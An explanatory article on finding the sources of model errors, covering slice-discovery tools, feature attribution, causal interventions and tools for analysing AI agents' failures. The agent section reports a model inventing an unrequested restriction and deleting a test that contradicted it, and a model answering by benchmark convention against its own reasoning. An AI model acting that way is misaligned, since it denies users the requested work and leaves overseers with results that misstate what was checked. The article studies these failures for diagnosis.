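# Using explanations to find the sources of model errors and bias

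## What counts as the source of a model's error?

Developers use explanation methods to find out why machine-learning models make mistakes. An explanation method links a model's output to the parts of the input, the training examples, or the internal components of the model that helped produce it. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that separate research communities formed around these three targets, each with its own vocabulary, though they use much the same techniques.

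*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of error developers hope to catch. Some police departments use a model to predict which officers are at risk of misconduct or an unjustified use of force. The ruling on whether an incident was justified comes long after the incident. If that ruling gets into the training records, the model can rely on information that nobody will have when it makes a real prediction. A ranking of the model's inputs by importance would then place the status of the case suspiciously near the top.

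In that case the source is easy to identify, but often it isn't, because "the source of the error" can mean four different things. A developer who has found one of them may still know little about the others.

### An X-ray classifier that reads a marker

A hypothetical classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Its developers train it on pooled images from a referral hospital and a walk-in clinic. At the hospital, 40% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia, and technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of the image. At the clinic, 10% have pneumonia, and nobody uses a marker. The classifier learns to use the marker as well as the lungs to make its predictions.

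Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this in real data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network that they trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either one, and heat maps showed it responding to a metal token in the corner. Ranking patients purely by hospital, without a glance at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

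Such a classifier is a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, of which the network in that study had about seven million. Training means giving the network labelled images and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce a measure of its mistakes. Developers hold back other labelled images, called test data, to check how the model performs on images it wasn't trained on. Test data usually come from the same hospitals as the training data, so a marker that predicts pneumonia in the training data also predicts it in the test data, and a model that relies on the marker can still score well. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, trained on images from both hospitals, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

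A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list, its activations, to the next layer. A neuron is a unit in a layer that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the total to produce one activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ from image to image. An embedding is a whole list of activations, often from the next-to-last layer, that summarizes the input. Images that the network treats alike have embeddings that are close together.

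Language models and many image models are transformers, a design that adds attention heads. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and images into square patches. For each of these pieces, an attention head calculates how much weight to give every piece it can draw on, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. Several heads run in parallel in one layer, which combines their results and adds them to the activations. A component is any part that researchers can study or change separately, such as a layer, a head or a neuron.

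### Four answers for one error

Suppose the developers test the classifier on 10,000 new X-rays, half from each place, and it gets 8% of them wrong, or 800. The clinic's pneumonia patients make up 500 of the images, and the classifier misses 24% of them, or 120. So 5% of the images account for 15% of the errors. The overall error rate doesn't show this, and it would barely change if the developers solved the problem. Bringing the error rate for those 500 patients down to that of everyone else would lower the overall rate from 8% to 7.2%.

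A subset like this one, whose members share a describable property, is called a slice. It shows where the error occurs. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example. A model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. Patients already under treatment therefore dominated the average, and the model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

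Finding a slice where the model fails doesn't explain why it fails there. The clinic's patients may have earlier and fainter pneumonia than people sick enough for a referral hospital, and that alone could explain the misses.

A developer can instead ask what in the image the classifier relies on, which here is the marker. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody wanted the model to learn. Developers can look for shortcuts with feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of one input contributes to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. A good heat map would highlight the corner of an X-ray from the referral hospital, but it would have nothing to highlight on a missed X-ray from the clinic, because the marker's absence misled the classifier.

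Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, reproduced that situation with farm animals. They put a red square on the training photos of sheep, left the cow photos unmarked, and trained a network to tell the two apart. The network then mistook many unmarked sheep for cows. A standard heat map for one of these mistakes highlighted mostly the sheep. The square showed up only when they searched for the training photos that most influenced the prediction, and then for the regions of those photos that mattered.

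Their search is a form of training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour. For the X-ray classifier, the source in this sense is the many images that pair a marker with pneumonia and the clinic images that pair a bare corner with healthy lungs. Every label may be correct, and no single image causes the error. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) explains why this makes the search difficult. In its fictional example, a developer's faulty script labels all five cars in her training set as animals. She corrects one label at random and retrains, but sees no change because the other four are still wrong. The paper compares this to an election won by 56 votes to 45, in which changing any one vote would not change the result. Its method therefore considers many alternative labellings of the training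 set and scores each example by how often flipping its label changes the outcome.

In the last of the four senses, the source of the error is the set of components inside the network that turn a bright shape in the corner into a higher pneumonia score. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for such a component in an image transformer with 144 heads. They found one head that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text with plausible tissue, the head's attention shifted towards the lungs. They then ablated the head, setting its contribution to zero, in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest disease. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had concentrated on the corner and for 5.2% of the others.

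Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information, so the diagnosis survives the removal of one. A simpler explanation, that the head attends to the text but the diagnosis never depended on it, fits the numbers about as well. They first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, so it did not learn to attend to text from any hospital's data. Removing two more suspect heads along with it did not show which explanation is right, because the changes were again similar in both groups of images (9.8% and 11.7%).

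### Where the fault enters

Developers also sort bugs by the stage at which they arise. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes faults in the training data, the model, and the test-time input.

- **Training data:** wrong labels, or a shortcut such as the marker.
- **Model:** defects in the parameters, as when a coding mistake resets some of the weights to random values before the classifier goes into use.
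- **Test-time input:** a mismatch in what the finished model receives. The clinic might buy a scanner that stores its images with the colours inverted, so that air looks white, and a sound classifier would then face pictures unlike any in its training data. (Zech and colleagues came across just such a difference between two makes of scanner at Mount Sinai.)

An error that belongs to one of these classes can have a source in several of the four senses. The marker is a fault in the training data, but the error appears in a slice of the test images and some component of the model computes it. Neither the images nor the component is broken, and the weights are what training on the flawed data produced. The classes can also be hard to tell apart. If a third hospital without markers adopts the classifier, its missed cases will look like a test-time fault, although its X-rays are fine. Adebayo and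 colleagues concede that their scheme may not neatly capture bugs with several causes.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose that, on the 10,000 test images, the classifier flags 42% of the patients with a marker and 12% of those without. Pneumonia is also more common among patients with a marker, affecting 40% of them compared with 10% of the others. A perfect classifier that ignored the marker would therefore show the same 30-point gap, so the correlation between marker and output doesn't show whether a classifier uses the marker.

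An intervention can show whether the marker causes the classifier to flag an X-ray. The developers paste the marker into the clinic's 5,000 X-rays, change nothing else, and run the classifier again. If the share it flags rises from 12% to 20%, the edit caused the rise. In causal inference, p(flag | marker) is the rate of flags among images that happen to have a marker, and p(flag | do(marker)) is the rate after someone adds one.

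*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on model internals often confuses association with causation. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to distinguish the claims that different kinds of evidence support. Observation supports a claim of association. An intervention supports the claim that changing one thing changes another, on average, over the inputs tested. It does not establish that the altered part is the only route to the behaviour, or that the effect will hold on new kinds of input.

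Developers can intervene on training data as well as on images. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. Tying disease to hospital made the model look better on patients from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because the images from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too wide to attribute to chance.

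An intervention needs a control, because pasting anything into an image may change a classifier's prediction. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, and their models' predictions shifted with the markers. Swapping random patches of the same size shifted the predictions significantly less. The random patches served as a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen targets of the same number and kind.

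The same idea applies to model components. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt its ability to complete a repeated sequence of words. On fresh examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, none of which matched the chosen five, and 0.051 for random heads drawn from the same layers. These heads therefore matter more than others. It is less clear whether they matter for copying in particular, because removing them also hurt the model on addition problems, and in a larger rerun the difference between the two tasks was no bigger than random heads would often produce.

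Explanation methods are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults to compare their results against. Researchers therefore test them on planted faults, which are errors put into the data or the model on purpose, such as the red square on the sheep. The planted faults in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* included birds that always appeared against sky. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes adding coughs to the training recordings of an emotion classifier; the explanation method picked out the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. Planted faults tend to be simpler than natural ones. The red square sits in one spot, whereas Zech and colleagues found that, in a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. A tool that finds the square could still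 miss most of the features that identify a hospital.

### Two meanings of bias

People who debug models use the word "bias" for two kinds of error. One is a difference in treatment or accuracy between groups of people, as when the classifier misses pneumonia more often in women than in men, or a language model suggests a lower salary for one name than for another. The other is a systematic skew in a model's outputs that need not involve any social group, such as a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user.

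Bias also has a statistical meaning. NIST, the US standards agency, describes statistical bias in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. It warns that this view does not cover all the risks that people mean by bias in AI. For example, suppose a model overestimates every man's risk of pneumonia by five points and underestimates every woman's by five. With equal numbers of men and women, the errors average to zero, so the model has no statistical bias overall, even though it treats the two groups differently.

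## On which kinds of input does the model fail?

Comparing men with women exposes an error that cancels out in the average, provided that the data record each patient's sex and somebody thinks to look. A weak group is harder to spot when two properties define it. The invented X-ray classifier misses 24% of the clinic's pneumonia patients, but a developer would see this only by looking at site and disease together. Comparing the overall error rates of the two sites would show nothing wrong with the clinic. The classifier flags 600 of the clinic's 5,000 patients, and 380 of those have pneumonia. The 220 false alarms and 120 missed cases give an error rate of 6.8%, which is better than the overall 8%.

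Nobody can check every such combination by hand, so researchers have built tools to search for slices automatically. How these tools search depends on whether the data has labelled attributes.

### Searching a table

Slice Finder, which Yeounoh Chung and colleagues introduced in 2019, works on tables in which each row is a case and each column an attribute, such as age or site. It defines a slice by one or more conditions, for example "site = clinic and diagnosis = pneumonia", after dividing numeric columns such as age into ranges. For each candidate, it compares the model's loss (a number for how wrong a prediction is) inside the slice with the loss on all other cases, and computes an effect size:

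effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

Dividing the gap by the spread of the losses shows whether it is large compared with the ordinary variation between cases. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, the clinic's pneumonia patients have a mean loss of 0.24 and everyone else 0.072, which gives an effect size of 0.48. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Slice Finder keeps a slice only if its effect size exceeds a threshold that the developer sets and a significance test shows that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

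The tool can search the candidates with a decision tree trained to separate the cases the model got wrong from those it got right. The tree splits the data on one condition at a time, perhaps first by site and then by diagnosis within each site, and every branch is a slice. This is fast, but the branches never overlap. If the tree splits on site first, a weakness that affects women at both sites can't appear as a single slice.

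A lattice search avoids that problem but takes more computation. It tests every slice defined by one condition, then every slice defined by two, and so on, until it has found as many as the developer asked for. Once a slice passes the tests, the search reports it and adds no further conditions, so the developer gets the simplest description that passes.

SliceLine, which Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm introduced in 2021, ranks slices by one score that trades error rate off against size:

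score = α × (slice error ÷ overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n ÷ slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of cases in the data, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the error rate counts relative to size. The whole dataset scores 0. With α = 0.95, the clinic's 500 pneumonia patients, whose error rate is three times the overall 8%, score 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A slice of 100 cases with an error rate of 40% scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15. Its error rate is five times the average, but it ranks below the whole dataset because it is small. At this setting, a slice of 100 needs an error rate of almost 50% to reach zero.

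If the developer raises α to 0.99, the smaller slice ranks first, with a score of 2.97 to the larger slice's 1.79. The choice of α can therefore determine which problem the developer sees first. Slice Finder would report the smaller slice under most thresholds, since that slice's effect size is 0.82. Neither formula includes how harmful an error is. If those 100 cases were people with an untreated collapsed lung, a developer would want them at the top of the list.

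SliceLine searches the same lattice, but it can skip most of it without missing a top slice. Adding a condition to a slice never increases its size or the number of errors in it, so SliceLine can calculate the highest score that any narrower version could reach. If that score is lower than those of the best slices found so far, it skips the narrower versions.

The attributes don't have to describe the input itself. OpenAI, for instance, has sliced ChatGPT traffic by the personality that users had selected.

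### Slices that look bad by accident

A table with 20 columns of five values each has 100 slices defined by one condition, 4,750 defined by two and 142,500 defined by three. Suppose a model errs on 8% of cases at random, so it has no weak slice. Among 5,000 slices of 50 cases each, about 28 will still have an error rate of 20% or more. A tool that ranked slices by error rate would put those 28 at the top.

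Testing each slice at the usual 5% significance level doesn't help much, because about 250 of the 5,000 harmless slices would be flagged by chance. Statisticians correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by that number, but it also misses many real problems. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. Slice Finder uses α-investing (unrelated to the α in SliceLine), which suits a search that may stop at any point. It starts with an allowance of permitted error. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery restores some.

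Even after correction, a slice with a real weakness will tend to look worse than it is, because the search picked it for its high error rate. To estimate the size of the gap, the developer has to measure the error rate again on cases the search didn't use. In the example, the error rates of the 28 accidental slices would drop back to around 8%.

### Images and text without attributes

Photos and free text have no columns to search, so one solution is to create them. HiBug (2023) and its successor HiBug2 (2025) use AI models to tag each picture with attributes such as its lighting or background. They then look for tags and combinations of tags that go with errors, so they can find only the patterns that the tags describe.

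Other tools start from embeddings, in which similar inputs lie close together, and name the weak slices later. The best known, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), finds and describes weak slices in three steps. Its running example is a bird detector trained on photos in which birds and sky usually appear together, so it reports birds in pictures of empty sky.

Domino first computes an embedding of every image, using a network such as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a text that fits it get embeddings close to each other. The embedding of a photo of a clear sky is therefore close to that of the words "blue sky".

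The second step is to group the images. An ordinary clustering algorithm would put similar pictures together whether or not the detector gets them wrong, so Domino's mixture model also sees the true label and the detector's prediction. It assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The algorithm adjusts the groups to make the data as probable as possible, which means maximizing this sum over all images:

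Σ log Σ P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

The inner sum runs over the groups. To find the maximum, the algorithm alternates between working out how well each image fits each group and recalculating the groups from the images that fit them. The exponent γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions. When γ is zero, the groups depend only on appearance. With a higher γ, the images in a group are more likely to share a kind of error, such as photos labelled "no bird" that the model classifies as "bird".

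In the third step, Domino finds a phrase to describe each group. It averages the embeddings of the images in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, because otherwise the best description might just be the name of that class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest one. Domino doesn't need access to the inside of the detector, so it also works on models that a company offers only through an online interface.

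Some methods cluster attribution maps in place of embeddings, which groups inputs by what the model relied on.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which they knew the model did worse. The data included photos of objects and faces, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings the weak slice was a rare subclass, making up 1% to 10% of its class. In others, a second property correlated with the label, as the sky does with birds, or a subclass had unusually many wrong labels. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed it in nearly two thirds. Its descriptions were right about as often. On everyday photos and faces, its first choice of phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of the rare subclasses, 41% of the correlations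 and 39% of the subclasses with wrong labels.

The choice of embeddings made a large difference. Many earlier tools cluster the activations of the classifier they are examining. In the tests on photos, these activations scored nearly 15 percentage points lower on precision-at-10 than embeddings from CLIP or from a large network trained on images alone. Precision-at-10 is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that truly belong to the known one. A plausible reason for the gap is that a classifier that has never learned to tell two subclasses apart gives them similar activations, so no clustering algorithm can separate them. The gap was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on the sky has to represent it.

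Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline in only one setting, where the errors came from correlations. The baseline simply sorts images by true label and prediction. When a shortcut causes the errors, most false alarms contain the shortcut and most misses lack it, so this sorting already separates most of the errors by whether they contain it. A developer who suspects a shortcut might well start by looking at false alarms and misses separately, before trying a more complex method.

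### Concepts and hypotheses

Domino uses CLIP to describe a slice, so the description may not match the reason the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background" for a photo of a bird, and then computes the class from those predictions alone. An error in the class must therefore come from the predicted concepts or from how the model combines them.

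CB-SLICE analyses only the images the model got wrong. For each concept, it sets the prediction to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the class probabilities change, weighting the two cases by the probability the model gave each. It keeps the concepts that change the class probabilities most and clusters the images by the model's confidence in those concepts. The clustering also favours groups of images that share the same true and predicted concepts. To explain a cluster, the tool changes the concepts again and reports those that most affect whether an image belongs to that cluster.

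Comparing these concepts with the true ones separates two kinds of failure. In the first kind, the model gets a concept wrong. In a test of adding two handwritten digits, one slice consisted of pairs in which the model read the right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In the second kind, every reported concept is correct but the class is still wrong. This typically happens when the combination is rare in the training data. Konforti and colleagues had coloured 90% of the images showing two 1s red, and on the uncoloured remainder the model recognized both digits but got the sum wrong. A developer would need more varied examples of the digit 3 to address the first problem and more pairs of uncoloured 1s to address the second, but couldn't tell which to collect from an error rate alone.

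Concepts can reveal less obvious causes of an error. In one slice of the Waterbirds dataset, the model mistook land birds for water birds because the background and a wrongly predicted size together misled it. It had predicted "medium size" for these birds, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. People usually blame errors on the background, since the dataset pairs most land birds with land and most water birds with water, but the model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly.

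The method requires someone to supply the concepts, and it will miss any weakness that none of them describes. If the model in use is an ordinary network, its developers also have to train a separate concept bottleneck model or build one on top of the network, and the resulting model may have different faults from the original.

An object detector, which finds and outlines each object in a picture, may find nine cars in a street photo but miss one bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses each object separately instead of the whole image. It starts with hypotheses in words. A language model generates some from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and others from descriptions of objects in the data. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then scores how well each hypothesis applies to each object. The score is between 0 and 1 and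 is based on the relative probability the model gives to "yes" and "no".

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. GH-ESD takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, moves a window along the list and fits a line to the errors within each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This test rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors followed no steady trend, and kept dumpsters that look like trucks. Picking the steepest of many slopes makes the accidents described above more likely, particularly as a window may contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which worked about equally well.

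Whole sentences described failures more efficiently than tags. A tag such as "occluded" can't express that a person is standing in front of a bicycle. On a benchmark for which human annotators had spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices, GH-ESD, which uses sentences, produced 102 slices, and 74% corresponded to a known weakness. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tags and combinations of tags, and 36% corresponded to a known weakness under a loose standard. GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.73, and HiBug2's was 0.63.

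Most of that came from the language model's general knowledge. Precision was 0.62 with only the model's own proposals and 0.21 with only the hypotheses drawn from the data. The tool may therefore be better at confirming familiar difficulties than at finding unexpected ones. The benchmark can't be used to test this, because its makers replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers, leaving only failures that experts had already named.

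Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, Domino's precision-at-10 is 1.00 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and between 0.53 and 0.72 in those by Konforti and colleagues. Konforti and colleagues searched images drawn from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are scarce. They avoided the official validation set because it contains extra examples of the slices the tools are supposed to find. A developer with a new problem doesn't have such a set, so the lower scores are probably more realistic.

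### Do people draw the right conclusion?

Before a developer can act on a set of pictures, somebody has to look at them and decide what they have in common. This step can go wrong even if the algorithm works as intended. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning.

The model was an ordinary image network that detects objects in everyday photos, with no deliberately planted faults. The team ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. PlaneSpot reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third and clusters the resulting points. For comparison, the team also made slices by picking errors at random. That gave 60 slices, 20 from each method. Each student saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them.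 For each slice, the student looked at 20 photos with the model's errors marked and wrote a hypothesis describing a group of images on which the model seemed to do badly. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses in all.

Johnson and colleagues then checked whether the model did badly on those groups. They used CLIP to rank photos by how well they fitted a student's description, went through the top of the list by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they couldn't find 15 matching photos, and judged the remaining 136.

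| Slices from | Correct hypotheses | Photos matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's may be real, but the study was too small to show it. The verdicts on individual groups are also uncertain. An accuracy of 50% measured on 15 photos has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a group whose true gap is near the 20-point threshold could be classified either way. That noise affects all three methods, though, so it doesn't explain Domino's large lead.

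The students found the slices from both tools easier to describe than random errors. However, the number of photos that matched a hypothesis had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two tools. This is evidence against treating coherence as a sign that a slice is useful, as researchers had often done, assuming that if most of a slice's photos fit one description, the model must do badly on everything that fits it.

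People also saw different things in the same pictures. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' slices. They agreed, for example, that the model failed on broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices.

A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm chose its members partly for being errors. Suppose that a detector misses 20% of 1,000 giraffes. In 300 of the photos the giraffe stands behind a fence, and the detector misses 60 of those, which is also 20%, so the fence makes no difference. But an algorithm that searches for similar pictures with many errors could easily return 20 photos of giraffes behind fences, 18 of them misses. Anyone who looked at these would wrongly conclude that fences confuse the detector. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools' design encourages this mistake, since it rewards slices with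 high error rates whether or not they represent the whole group.

To avoid this mistake, a developer has to select the test images by the description alone. The developer sets aside some data before the search begins and writes down the description as precisely as possible. Somebody who can't see the model's predictions then collects images that fit the description, including any giraffes behind fences that the detector found. The developer compares the error rate on these images with the rate on other images of the same class. In the example, both rates would be around 20%, and the hypothesis would fail. If the gap is real, the same images also give a fairer estimate of its size.

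Several students wanted to see more photos than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check how good the description was. Most existing interfaces retrieve the examples most similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose also searching for counterexamples, which might keep people from getting attached to their first idea.

### When an agent fails

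For AI agents, it may be better to group failures by the kind of mistake than by input. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and the record of what it did is called a trace. An agent may make the same kind of mistake on two tasks that have nothing visible in common, and fail both.

NVIDIA released an open-source tool for finding such patterns in November 2026. *AutoFA* (2026), a summary of the announcement for Korean PyTorch users, defines a failure mode as behaviour that recurs across many traces, sometimes in different benchmarks. In one example from the benchmark CharXiv, NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was asked which line in a chart always stays above the others. It correctly noted in its reasoning that no line does. It then reasoned that benchmark questions usually expect a line as the answer,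 and picked the yellow one in all three attempts. Answering by convention in this way accounted for 21% of the model's failures on CharXiv and 26% on another benchmark, BabyVision.

Grouping failures by mechanism changes how a developer would try to fix them. A developer who sorted these failures by input would see errors on charts and would probably add more charts to the training data. NVIDIA suspects that "none" was almost never the right answer to the training questions. If so, adding more charts with the same kind of questions would not help, but adding questions that have no answer might. The announcement presents this explanation as a guess, and testing it would require training a model on such questions.

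The tool assigns each failure one cause from an existing list, and it has a coding agent read the traces for patterns that the list lacks. The list alone can be too coarse. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, reports that a single category, "observation failure", covered 89% of the failures on BabyVision. When the agent finds a new pattern, it writes a small program that detects it. Developers can run the program on the next version of the model to see whether the problem has become rarer.

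NVIDIA compared AutoFA with a simpler agent that writes its detectors in one go. From 4,110 failures, AutoFA produced 31 failure modes that met the quality criteria, and the simpler agent produced one. NVIDIA chose the data and the judge for this comparison. Barlark adds that AutoFA's detectors matched the behaviour they were meant to find in 78% to 90% of the cases reviewed, against 60% to 69% for the simpler agent's. But the two tied at 0.75 in a run that pooled all four benchmarks, so AutoFA's advantage depends on how one runs the comparison.

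Some failures are caused by defects in the benchmark rather than by the model. Barlark attributes 11% of the failures on CharXiv to wrong reference answers, and 8% of the failures across four visual benchmarks to defects in the task or the grader. In the example analysis that NVIDIA published for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, *AutoFA* counts 62 failures in which the grader rejected a correct answer. All 62 come from just ten problems, which are the ones to repair in the benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* explains that if developers use failures as a training signal, a defective task penalizes the agent for correct behavior. People can reliably distinguish agent limitations from task defects, at least in software engineering. Human annotators who sorted failures into these two categories reached an agreement of 0.929, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

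Failure modes carry the same risk as slices of images, because the search for them also starts from failures. In another of NVIDIA's examples, the model GLM-5.3 had to add a feature to a programming language. It imposed a restriction that the task didn't mention, wrote a test that contradicted the restriction, and then deleted the test. The hidden tests checked that case. Invented rules like this one accounted for nine of the model's 35 failures on the benchmark. The count leaves out the times the model invented a rule and still succeeded, so it doesn't show how much inventing rules raises the risk of failure.

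*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests an explanation of an agent's failure by writing new tasks that change the setting but keep the condition thought to have caused the failure, then running the same agent on them. For example, if a report is missing because the agent tends to stop before saving its work, it should also be missing when the calculation is easy, whereas if the calculation was too hard, the failure should disappear. Tests of 22 agent configurations on ten benchmarks yielded 1,244 explained failures and 536 descriptions of failure modes.

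Developers can also change the agent and see whether the failure becomes rarer. Google's open-source tool AQuA looks for recurring failures in the sessions of deployed agents and traces them to the agent's code. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA) to Diagnose Production AI Agent* (2026) describes a replay of 32 sessions. After developers changed the prompts, the agent bypassed seat selection in two sessions, down from 15, and omitted dietary preferences in none, down from seven.

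Rerunning an agent on every test is expensive, and slices can reduce the cost. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups a coding agent's test tasks by how the agent behaved on them, for example by how much it switched between reading, editing and testing code. The method looks for groups in which the agent mostly succeeds or mostly fails, so that a few tasks can represent the rest. After a change to the model or the prompt, it runs those few tasks and uses the shifts in behaviour to decide which groups to test first. Testing in this order revealed the worsened groups sooner than testing in random order.

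## Which parts of the input is the model relying on?

A slice shows where a model fails, but not what the model relied on there. Developers usually investigate that with feature attribution. Every attribution score comes from comparing the input, explicitly or implicitly, with an altered version of it. Methods alter the input differently, so they can produce different scores for the same prediction.

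### Gradients

The simplest method computes a gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter with all other pixels unchanged. The gradient can mislead because it reflects only tiny changes to the image. Suppose the invented X-ray classifier gives a score of min(1, 2b), where b is the brightness of the marker on a scale from 0 to 1. The score reaches 1 at half brightness and stays there. The gradient is therefore zero for a fully bright marker, even though erasing the marker would lower the score from 1 to 0.

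Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the image with a baseline, often a completely black picture. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1, so the marker gets 1 × 1 = 1, the whole score. A pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets zero, so with a black baseline, no black pixel can count as important.

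### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In machine learning, the features are the players. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

Suppose a simpler classifier uses only two features, the marker and a cloudy patch in the lung:

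| Marker | Cloudy patch | Pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% |
| yes | no | 30% |
| no | yes | 40% |
| yes | yes | 90% |

For a patient with both the marker and the patch, the method divides the 80-point rise from 10% to 90% between the two features. If the marker comes first, it adds 20 points and the patch then adds 60. If the patch comes first, it adds 30 and the marker then adds 50. Averaging the two orders gives the marker 35 points and the patch 45. Alone, the marker adds 20 points and the patch adds 30, and the method splits the remaining 30 equally between them.

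The baseline here is a patient with neither feature. Suppose a clinic patient has the patch but no marker, and scores 40%. The marker gets zero because neither this patient nor the baseline has one. Now suppose the baseline is instead a healthy patient at the referral hospital, with a marker and clear lungs, who scores 30%. Removing the marker lowers the score by 20 points if it happens before adding the patch and by 50 if it happens after. Averaged over both orders, the missing marker gets −35 and the patch gets +45. A developer can therefore discover that a missing marker misled the classifier only if the baseline has a marker. Some methods average over many training examples as baselines, which would include X-rays with markers.

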